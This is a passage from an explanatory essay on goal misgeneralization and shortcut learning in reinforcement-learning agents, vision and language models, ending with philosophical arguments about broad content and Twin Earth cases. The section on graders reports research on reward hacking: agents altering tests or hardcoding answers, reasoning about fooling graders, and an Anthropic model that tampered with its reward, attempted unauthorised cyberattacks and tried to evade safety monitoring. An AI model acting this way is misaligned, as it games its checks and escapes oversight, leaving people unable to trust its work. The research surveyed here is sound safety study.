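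The goal of reaching the end is ambiguous, because every level ends in a wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore tested agents in levels where the character could pass through the end wall. Agents reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" describes their behaviour better than "go to the wall". However, the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the policy and the critic had learned different proxies from the same training.

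Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in only 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in just the last fifth of the level went on to find it anywhere in the level.

### Corners, colours, keys and shields

In a maze, correcting the agent's behavior took more varied training. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner when they put the cheese elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training. The mouse did better as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large, long after the corner had stopped being a perfect predictor of reward.

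In another maze, an agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line, then offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, and nothing in training settled that. Brown and Young found the opposite preference, for shape over colour. Both experiments used the same training algorithm and broadly similar networks, so it is hard to predict which of two cues an agent will follow when the cues coincide in training.

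A proxy can also be a means to the intended goal. In Keys and Chests, an agent collects keys to open chests. Each chest takes one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, so it was always short of keys. When they reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

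In these experiments the researchers changed the environment, but an agent can also change it. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always around, so shields were useful. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps didn't have this problem, because it had already encountered situations without monsters.

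Another of their agents earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. The agent never stopped learning, and there was no separate test. As it got better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could never recover. People often discover that they have confused two things because an action fails, but the discovery helps only if they can still act on it.

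Shah and colleagues also found a case without reinforcement learning. They showed Gopher, a language model, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknowns, in which the model asks for the missing values before answering. Gopher then handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?"

### How many exceptions an agent needs

Langosco and colleagues didn't try percentages between 0 and 2 in CoinRun, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues covered this range in three grid worlds, where a mouse moves around a 13 by 13 grid with randomly placed walls. They varied α, the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals, from 0.00001 to 0.1, and also tried 0 and 1 for comparison. They tested each agent on 256 levels that distinguish the goals.

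With standard training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, agents needed roughly these shares to generalise correctly:

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10 per cent |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1 per cent |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10 per cent |

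These percentages amount to many mazes. Training in Cheese in the Corner lasted 200 million steps, and no episode could last more than 128, so each agent played at least 1.5 million mazes. An agent trained with the cheese away from the corner in 1 per cent of mazes met more than 15,000 such mazes and still failed the test. Its training was therefore far from a strict twin case. Agents can learn a proxy despite plenty of evidence against it, if that evidence is a small enough share of their training.

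The thresholds also depend on how long training lasts. In Cheese on a Dish, with α at 0.001, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued beyond 200 million steps. This fits the theory, since longer training should make agents less likely to end up with a policy that is only nearly optimal. But when distinguishing levels were even rarer, 1.5 billion steps of standard training worked less well than 200 million steps of most methods that searched for such levels.

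### Searching for the exceptions

These methods are practical versions of the adversary that looks for levels where the agent has high regret. They store about 4,000 levels, estimate the agent's regret in each, and train it mostly on those where the estimate is highest. The simpler method can only reuse levels that the original mixture has produced. ACCEL, which is more flexible, also makes altered copies, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point.

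In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods produced agents that generalised correctly when 1 per cent of training levels separated the two goals, while standard training failed. ACCEL did best when given the exact regret, computed from the best possible route through each level. With exact regret, it was robust in all three worlds at every non-zero share tested, including one level in 100,000. ACCEL needed only one such level to start with, because it could fill its store with variations of that level.

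Designers of real systems usually can't calculate the best possible score, so the researchers also tested an estimate of regret, which is the highest score the agent has achieved in a level minus its current average. The estimate worked fairly well in the two cheese worlds but failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL using it did worse than standard training.

This is probably because chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent rarely gets a high score there by luck. Suppose a level has three chests and the mouse has never opened more than one. The estimate is then based on one chest being the best possible result, so when the mouse opens one, its estimated regret is zero. The adversary drops the level, even though the mouse needs levels like it.

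Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*) found that existing regret estimates generally miss difficult levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. Their estimate identifies these levels better, especially when combined with a new way of generating levels. These methods may also help in Keys and Chests, but the result in that small grid is a reason to doubt that regret-based training already works in large environments.

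Choosing levels with the lowest scores instead of the highest regret doesn't work either. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, about 80 per cent of the stored levels were mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. No agent can learn anything from those mazes, and the resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

When α was zero, neither the simpler method nor the main version of ACCEL could prevent the failure, because ACCEL's edits never moved the cheese out of the corner. Another version of ACCEL, whose edits could put the cheese anywhere, succeeded even then because the adversary could reach the kind of level that the theory requires.

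### A wrong goal or a lack of skill

An agent may also miss the cheese because it can no longer find its way around. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference between this failure and pursuing the wrong goal with an agent from earlier research, which had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it skilfully avoided the obstacles and followed the partner from one penalty to the next. It did far worse than an agent acting at random, although it could observe the penalties.

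The agent with the upside-down view is an exception like the thirsty man who has had a stroke. The agent with the bad partner is more like Oedipus, because its abilities work normally. Anyone who predicted its route from the goal its designers rewarded would be wrong repeatedly, for the same reason each time. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents' failures were consistent across random seeds, so Fodor couldn't dismiss them as exceptions without a pattern.

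Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to make the distinction. Their method compares how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some reward with how probable it is if the agent is reacting to what is in front of it by a fixed rule. They tried this on artificial paths through a grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced a path straight to the goal's old location, and about 0.07 for a mostly random path.

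Behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization only if it is goal-directed and earns low reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally defined how low the reward must be. The omission hardly matters for an agent that runs past the coin, but it does for intermediate cases like the agent with the shields, which collected fewer apples than it should have but didn't ignore them.

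Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a simpler check, scoring their agents by the proxy goal as well as the intended one. Poor navigation can't explain why some agents failed to reach the cheese in distinguishing levels, because those agents did well in ordinary levels and also scored well on reaching the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, where the proxy is harder to score, the agents carried more keys than they could use, which poor navigation can't explain either.

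However, the agents' goals weren't always clear-cut. The researchers tested individual agents from Cheese in the Corner in a single maze, moving the cheese to 122 different places. Some agents found it in many places but not in others, so neither "seeks the cheese" nor "seeks the corner" fully describes them.

Brown and Young provide broader evidence that behaviour in new situations is orderly. In one part of their study, they trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. Some agents then had further training on a second object. No agent had to choose between two objects in training, so nothing required its choices to be consistent. They then tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

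For each agent, the researchers used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a rating, like a chess player's. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the ratings correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents had something like a stable order of preference, even for colours and shapes they had never seen. The study used only one type of network and trained each agent once, so the exact figure may differ for other networks or training runs.

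### Environments built to contain a proxy

We can't estimate from these experiments how often goal misgeneralization happens in ordinary training, because the researchers mostly designed the training so that the two goals coincided. In the original maze game, for example, the cheese could be anywhere, and Langosco and colleagues put it in the corner to make the corner a proxy for the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also made one of their proxies, the dish, easier to learn. Their network receives the maze as a stack of grids, with separate grids for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. In Cheese on a Dish, they showed the dish on six identical grids. When they used only one, standard training was fairly robust even when few levels distinguished the goals. The threshold of 1 per cent therefore depends partly on how they presented the dish.

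Much of the later work has the same limitation. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a simplified Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a physical robot that learned to take a book from a shelf from demonstrations instead of rewards. It had to pull the book out horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. The researchers arranged the demonstrations so that horizontal pulls usually came with a white background. When they tested the robot against white, it often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and the top book fell. It succeeded 44 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after they rebalanced the demonstrations. The experiment shows that the problem isn't confined to simple games, but the researchers had put the misleading cue there themselves.

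Two of the cases are more natural. In CoinRun, the coin was at the end of every level before anyone used the game to study proxies. Shah and colleagues say they found the agent that followed its partner "in the wild", because other researchers had trained it for another purpose. These cases show that proxies can arise without anyone planting them, but researchers who look for striking failures won't get a representative sample.

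Checking what agents learn in many ordinary environments would give a better estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) does part of this by testing agents on more than 224 variations of over 33 standard Atari games. Most of the variations make a game simpler, so a human player should do at least as well as before, and an agent that does worse has probably relied on a shortcut. But a lower score alone doesn't show that the agent is competently pursuing another goal. To show that, researchers would have to identify a likely proxy in each game and score the agent on it, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with the corner and the dish.

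## Shortcuts in image models, language models and their agents

Researchers planted most of the misleading cues in those games, but many also occur naturally in ordinary data. Cows usually stand on grass, for example, so a network can learn to label photographs of cows by detecting grass. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gathered cases like this from across machine learning and argued that they are symptoms of a single problem.

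A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the designers wanted the network to use. A network that relies on one does well on new examples from the same source as its training data, so an ordinary test doesn't reveal the problem. It fails on examples that differ systematically from those data, such as a photograph of a cow on a beach.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network sorted new pictures of this kind easily, but once location no longer matched shape, it did no better than guessing. It could have used shape, or counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and either rule would have fitted the training pictures as well as location did.

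John Zech and colleagues (2018) studied a network that had picked up a shortcut nobody designed. It detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospitals almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that appeared on one hospital's scans. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so recognising the hospital was enough to guess reasonably well. More scans from the same hospitals would not have exposed the mistake, because the token would have predicted pneumonia in those too.

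Animals also find unintended cues when an experimenter makes two things coincide. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that used the smell of paint to find their way through a maze. The rats had seemed to be telling apart subtle shades of the paint, though rats have poor colour vision. This apparent ability disappeared when the researchers controlled for smell.

### Why training favours some cues

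If two cues fit the training data equally well, their fit can't explain why a network learns one rather than the other. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input.

They tested this with artificial data in which every example contained two hidden numbers, a core cue and a shortcut. The core cue was right 90 per cent of the time. They varied how often the shortcut was right and how strongly it showed up in the input. When both cues were right 90 per cent of the time, networks relied more on the stronger one. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong but right only 85 per cent of the time, networks still relied on it more than the best possible classifier would.

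This bias grew as the researchers added layers to the network. It nearly vanished in linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, but adding one layer of nonlinear units brought it back. Hermann and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that two-layer linear networks lack the bias while a common nonlinear kind has it. Practical networks are deep and nonlinear, so some preference for easy cues is probably unavoidable.

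Size can make a cue in a picture more available. Hermann and colleagues trained an image network on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape was a clue to the right answer. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was the better guide. This may be why networks often rely on the background of a photograph, which usually takes up more room than the object. It also fits the dish experiment, in which the dish was more likely to become a proxy when it appeared on six grids instead of one.

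Geirhos and colleagues give another reason, which is that the usual training objective for classifiers does little to make a network learn more once it has found a simple cue that works. They compare this to the blocking effect in animals. An animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food may fail to learn that a new signal predicts it just as well.

So when cues coincide, which one a network uses depends systematically on the network's design, the training method and how the cues appear in the input, but not on which cue the designers had in mind.

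### Texture, shape and a disputed result

The best-known claim about which cues image networks prefer is that they go by texture, whereas people go by shape. In 2019, Geirhos and another group of colleagues used software to combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People usually identified the images by shape, while convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition, usually went by texture. The researchers had trained these networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

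In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this interpretation. They point out that the software spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the texture brought colours and bits of outline with it. The human participants had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

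Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, rather than setting two against each other, and measured how much accuracy was left. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. They smoothed surfaces to weaken texture, and cut pictures into squares and shuffled them to disrupt shape. Shuffling 9 large squares broke up the overall outline, while shuffling 36 small ones broke up local details as well. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives the percentage of their original accuracy that people and three networks kept.

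| | Texture smoothed | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

ResNet50 is a convolutional network, and CLIP learned from pictures paired with text. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

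The table supports the claim about local shape, but the ResNet50 with basic training still depended on texture much more than people did. It lost a fifth of its accuracy when the researchers smoothed the texture, while people lost only 2 per cent. The two methods also measure different things. Removing a cue shows how much a network needs it, but finding out how the network will label a cat with elephant skin still requires setting the cues against each other. The researchers chose most of their photographs because a ResNet50 was very confident about them, so the results may not hold for harder pictures.

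The two versions of ResNet50 have the same design, but modern training more than doubled the accuracy that remained after the finest shuffling. Networks trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture. Relying on texture needn't be a fault, since it is a sensible way to recognise something like a ploughed field.

### Shortcuts in vision-language models

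Modern systems learn from far more varied material than ImageNet. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. For example, a model may answer that the weather is rainy because somebody is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is shining.

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, in several steps:

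1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
2. They asked GPT-4o which errors were due to a misleading cue. It picked out 1,717, and human reviewers agreed about 194.
3. For each of these, they generated ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it, all with the same right answer.
4. They kept a case if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower with the cue present.

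This left 124 cases. The researchers then tested 15 models on the original pictures, and none scored above 37.9 per cent, which is below the 40.7 per cent expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64 and 85 per cent.

GPT-4o's low score means little, because the researchers started from its mistakes. The scores of the twelve models that were not used to choose the cases are more informative. OpenAI's o3 got 85 per cent of the ordinary questions right, but only 29 per cent of the original SpuriVerse questions and 50 per cent of those with generated pictures. Models trained separately therefore seem to share many of the same shortcuts. All 15 models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

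Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its score from 16 to 42 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Further training helped more. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small model, on some of the shortcuts and tested it on others. Its score rose from 35.2 to 45.6 per cent after training on original pictures and to 78.4 per cent after training on the more numerous generated ones. But training on the generated pictures lowered its score on ordinary questions from 81.2 to 67.2 per cent.

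The researchers take the improvement as evidence that models can learn to ignore misleading cues in general, and the loss as evidence that the models had been relying on shortcuts to answer ordinary questions. But the model may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, because the most obvious cue in every training picture pointed to a wrong one. That would be a new shortcut, and it would fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Mixing ordinary questions into the training recovered about half of the loss, and the model still scored 64.8 per cent on the misleading pictures.

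### Grammar and telltale words

In text, a shortcut can be a sentence pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked a language model "Where is Paris located?" and it answered "France". It gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but makes no sense.

To test this under controlled conditions, they gave OLMo-2 models further training on facts of several kinds, such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, then completed 94 per cent of the facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40 per cent in a pattern from another kind of fact. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93 per cent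 of the time. When they used random words of the right parts of speech instead, it did so only 13 per cent of the time. Grammar alone was therefore usually not enough to produce the original answer, so the nonsense question about Paris isn't typical.

Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models without retraining them. On a set of questions about whether messages were positive or negative, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 85 per cent with familiar patterns to 48 per cent with unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 69 to 36 per cent. They call the GPT-4o results speculative because they can't confirm that OpenAI trained the model on these data.

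Their method has a more serious weakness. They classed a pattern as familiar or unfamiliar for a particular message by whether the model had already answered correctly with it, then tested both groups with slightly different wording. A model that failed with one wording will often fail again with a similar one, whether or not it has linked grammar to subject matter. The controlled experiment is therefore better evidence, because the researchers knew which patterns the model had trained on.

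A network may not use a cue even if it predicts the right answer in the training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *UNMASK* with two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, sentence pairs containing the word "never" were often contradictions because of how people had written the examples.

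Their program first searches the data for surface patterns that predict an answer. A language model then edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the right answer. If the network's confidence in the associated answer drops reliably, they conclude that it was using the pattern. BERT used nine of the ten patterns they selected, and RoBERTa used six. In one pattern, the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". This raised the odds of contradiction tenfold, but neither network used it. An audit based only on correlations in the data would have counted it as a shortcut.

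When an example contained several patterns, the program usually removed them together, so the measured drop may exaggerate the effect of any single pattern. But this approach gets closer to what we need to know than a list of mistakes does, because it can detect that a network used a cue even when its answer was right.

### Why a collection of failures gives no base rate

Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests on which most current models struggle, since researchers have limited time and learn little from easy ones. This is good advice for improving models, but the failure rate on such a test is high partly because researchers chose it for being hard.

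SpuriVerse contains 124 cases from 55,911 questions, or about 0.2 per cent. This isn't the rate at which models use shortcuts, because the researchers started from errors, and a model that follows a shortcut is right whenever the shortcut is reliable. Suppose one model follows shortcuts on 4,000 of 10,000 questions and another on 400, and the shortcuts mislead each model 40 times. Collecting errors would turn up 40 for each model, although the first uses shortcuts ten times as often.

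The same problem affects tests that researchers build around known shortcuts. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, trained BERT in the ordinary way on three language datasets. Its average accuracy was 87.8 per cent on examples like those in training, but 50.7 per cent on test sets where the usual shortcuts fail. Nobody planted the shortcuts, but these results don't show how many other datasets have similar ones or how often a user would encounter them.

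To estimate a base rate, researchers would have to draw tasks at random from those that people train networks on. For each task, they would list the cues that correlate with the right answer, change them one at a time, and count how often the network's answer changes when it shouldn't. Ravuru and Srivastava's method could do part of this, but they chose ten of the strongest patterns from one dataset, so BERT's result of nine out of ten isn't a base rate.

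Fodor's critics would need a count that includes shortcuts that have caused no errors so far, since the jade villagers were in a Twin Earth case long before anyone brought them the other mineral. Researchers have found shortcuts that nobody planted in many kinds of data, and have found that quite different models use them. It is a reasonable but unproven conjecture that most large training sets contain such shortcuts.

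### The task and the grader

Companies now train many agents on tasks that a computer can grade. A coding agent, for example, may earn its reward when its program passes a set of tests. The agent normally has to write a correct program to pass, so doing the task and passing the tests nearly coincide. But sometimes the agent can pass without doing the task, perhaps by storing the expected answers in its program or altering the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. Geirhos and colleagues counted it as shortcut learning, and gave the example of an algorithm that paused a game of Tetris so it could never lose.

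Reward hacking differs from the maze because the reward rule itself is flawed. In the maze, the rule was correct, and running to the corner earned as much reward as finding the cheese. If a grader has a loophole, the agent can meet situations in training where exploiting it earns more reward than doing the task as intended. Training on those situations teaches the agent to satisfy the grader. The goal remains ambiguous only in tasks without a loophole, where an honest agent and one that cares only about the grader would earn the same reward.

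*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that modern agents often cheat on automated tests, sometimes against instructions, and reason explicitly about fooling the grader. It quotes a finding that 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. The figure covers only episodes in which the model hacked, so it doesn't measure how often models hack.

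Impossible coding problems provide a clearer test, because an agent can't pass them honestly. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5 per cent of such problems under one condition and 20 per cent under another, the lowest rates of any model in the comparison. Both rates come from problems where the two goals always call for different actions. To estimate how often the model hacks in ordinary use, we would also need to know how often users give it such problems.

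In *training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), researchers at Anthropic examined what a model learns from loopholes. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, on 80 environments from its real training known to be hackable. In simulated tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. But it behaved well in tests without a clear grader.

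If the training had simply made Hacker-Opus malicious, it should also have misbehaved where it had nothing to gain. The researchers conclude that it seeks reward within the current episode, which explains both results. But they deliberately chose training environments with loopholes, so the experiment shows that such training can produce a reward-seeking model without showing how often ordinary training does.

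Other studies disagree about how far the effects of reward hacking spread. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become more broadly misaligned. It generalised very little beyond seeking reward where reward was fairly easy to get. The article contrasts this with two results from 2025. Betley and colleagues found that training a model to imitate insecure code made it give malicious advice and say that humans should be enslaved. MacDiarmid and colleagues, at Anthropic, found strong and consistent misalignment after training a model on real coding environments and synthetic documents.

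The training methods differ too much for these results to contradict one another. Imitating bad code differs from discovering a hack by trial and error, and the synthetic documents may have affected how the model interpreted what it was doing. The narrower result also agrees with part of what Anthropic reported about Hacker-Opus, which misbehaved only for the sake of reward. Researchers have shown that an agent can learn to pursue the grader's approval across many tasks, but it is still uncertain which features of training turn this into broader misconduct.

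It is also hard to tell whether a model is trying to please the grader or the user when the same work would please both. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog proposes changing what the model believes about the grader. For example, researchers could train a model on documents that describe the grader as preferring one style of code. If the model then switches to that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users prefer the style too. OpenAI developed a contrastive version of the procedure to separate these explanations. The method is similar to moving the cheese, but researchers change the model's beliefs instead of the maze.

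Tests before release can miss these problems. Anthropic acknowledges in *alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* that its audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as what it later found. It has since added tests that include a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted limits. An agent that stays within the limits must fail it, so the test separates the two goals. Anthropic is also trying to repair or remove training environments that reward misconduct, which removes the cause and doesn't rely on catching every case later.

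### Broader training, larger models and asking for help

Broad training data seem to help. CLIP came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' experiment. RoBERTa, which had more extensive initial training than BERT, scored 74 per cent on a test designed to defeat a shortcut based on shared words, compared with BERT's 52. But when Ravuru and Srivastava trained both models to recognise toxic comments, RoBERTa did slightly worse than BERT on the group of comments where each model did worst. Many of the shortcuts in that task involved mentions of particular social groups.

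The evidence is mixed on whether larger models rely less on shortcuts. Korakakis and colleagues found that larger models of the same family did better on tests that break shortcuts, though a large gap remained. In SpuriVerse, the 90-billion-parameter Llama model did better than the 11-billion-parameter version on ordinary questions but worse on the misleading ones. None of these models is large by current standards, so the results don't establish that shortcuts will persist however large models become.

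Better training can also reduce the problem without the losses that Yang and colleagues saw. Korakakis and colleagues use a small network to find training examples that break the usual shortcuts, assuming these are the ones it gets wrong. While training the main network, they blend its internal representation of an ordinary example with that of one of these exceptions that has the same right answer. This raised BERT's average accuracy on the three shortcut-breaking tests from 50.7 to 67.1 per cent and lowered its accuracy on ordinary examples by only 0.4 points. The method works only if the training data contain some exceptions, just as the simpler methods for finding useful mazes couldn't help when the cheese was always in the corner.

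People can also look things up or ask someone, and language models can increasingly do both. This could protect a model from shortcuts, but only if it notices that it should check. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that it will. The researchers invented 20,000 people and trained small models on facts about some of them, such as their birthplaces and employers. They controlled how well a person's surname predicted these facts. They also trained the models to answer "I don't know" about people the models had never encountered.

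As surnames became a better guide to the answer, the models said "I don't know" less often about unfamiliar people. Larger models did no better, though the largest had only about a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues then gave factual questions to several existing models, including GPT-5. The models were more confident in an answer, even a wrong one, when it often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the subject of the question. A shortcut can therefore keep a model from checking its answer by making it more confident.

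These experiments measured confidence and refusals, not whether a model with a search tool would use it. A system that always searches before answering wouldn't need to detect its own uncertainty, and a coding agent can run its program and check the result. Models with tools therefore plausibly correct many shortcuts that would mislead a model answering from memory, but these studies don't measure how many. Gopher's question "What's 6?" shows that a habit of asking questions isn't reliable in itself.

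Investigation can also make things worse when an agent pursues a high score, because investigating what a user meant could also reveal how the grader works. MIRI's overview describes agents that already reason about their graders, and Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

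## Whether a learned shortcut is a twin case

Fodor's argument was about twin cases, which require two subjects that are identical inside, live in different environments and have states that differ in broad content. Networks often rely on shortcuts, but a network that labels cows by looking for grass is a single subject, so it can't be a twin case on its own, even if it mislabels cows on a beach.

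### Three situations that look alike

The maze program appears in three situations that are easy to confuse, because in each of them its behaviour may not match the goal that someone attributes to it:

- **Twin training runs.** One designer rewards reaching the cheese and another rewards reaching the corner. The cheese is always in the corner, so they end up with identical networks.
- **A moved network.** One network trains in mazes with the cheese in the corner and then works in mazes with the cheese elsewhere.
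- **A mistaken cue.** One network could have learned to follow either the cheese or the corner. It learned to follow the corner, which isn't what its designer wanted.

| | Identical inside? | Different environments? | Different broad content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin training runs | Yes | Yes, the reward rules differ | Yes, if content depends on what earned the reward |
| A moved network | Yes, while its weights stay fixed | Yes | Not at first, on most theories |
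| A mistaken cue | There is only one network | No | There is nothing to compare |

Only twin training runs plainly fit the definition. Their weak point is that the two programs went through exactly the same mazes, whereas Oscar and Twin Oscar drank different liquids. But the runs differed in what caused the reward. The first designer's code compared the mouse's position with the cheese's, and the second designer's code compared it with the corner. A theory of content can therefore give the programs different goals if it takes account of what earned the reward, but not if it considers only what they observed or what they would do.

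If the twin programs' goals do differ, no test of the programs could reveal it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues argue in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to attribute goals. An agent may fail from lack of ability, or behave well while pursuing a different goal, so they recommend examining its internal states too. This is good advice for most agents, but the twin programs also have the same internal states, so someone would have to read the designers' code to find the difference.

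The moved network resembles Oscar when he has just arrived on Twin Earth. If it acquired its goal in training, moving it doesn't change the goal. A longer stay might change what Oscar's thoughts are about, but a network often learns nothing after deployment because engineers have fixed its weights. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) holds that a system that has stopped learning is still an agent, because its earlier learning still explains what it does.

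*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues instead that the content of a network's states depends on what people use the network for. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, even if its training only taught it to predict the next word. Parts of a network that nobody understands can have functions too. Similarly, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because of minerals the Romans knew nothing about, but those minerals still served the builders' purpose. The main argument for this view is that researchers who study a network's internal states usually want to know why it succeeds or fails at its present job.

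On this theory, deployment can create twins immediately. If one customer uses a copy of the maze program to find cheese and another uses a copy to find corners, the two identical networks may differ in content. Companies run many copies of the same model for different purposes, so such twins would be very common.

But they would resemble Burge's arthritis patient more than Oscar, because the difference comes from other people. Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, excludes that kind of case by counting an expression as "Twin-Earthable" only if twins can use it for different things without deferring to anyone else. "Water" meets this condition, but "zero" doesn't. The theory also has trouble with the corner-seeking mouse. Under it, a part of a network gets its function by contributing to the network's job, but once the cheese has moved, the part that steers towards the corner doesn't help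 find it.

A mistaken cue involves one network with one history, so it is closer to the frog, whose past meals fit two descriptions equally well.

### Whether the designers named the wrong goal

A defender of broad content can answer that the corner-seeking mouse's goal is to reach the corner, which is in the maze, not in the network. This goal is broad even in the strict sense, because an identical network would run to the top right corner instead of the top left if an engineer mirrored everything it observed and every sideways move it made.

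The mouse example then shows only that the designer attributed the wrong broad goal to the mouse. Similarly, a doctor who discovers that a patient keeps asking for water because he is lonely changes her mind about what he wants, but she doesn't conclude that what people want has nothing to do with the world around them.

AI researchers often describe these agents in the same way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, gives the CoinRun agent's goal as "go to the end of the level". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that the environment partly defines an agent's goal, so a mouse can be directed towards a goal without being aware of all of it.

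The best reply is that this answer identifies the mouse's goal by where it runs once the cheese and the corner are separated, which some theories of broad content don't allow. Butlin thinks a system has goals only if it has the right history. In reinforcement learning, a program comes to favour certain actions because they lead to more reward over a whole episode, partly by changing what the program encounters next. An image classifier learns only to give the right answer to each picture, so it has a function but no goals.

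Butlin holds that a program can behave just like a reinforcement learner and still have no goals, if engineers trained it to copy the learner by showing it the right move for each situation. If we can't tell from a program's behaviour whether it has a goal, we probably can't tell from behaviour alone which goal it has.

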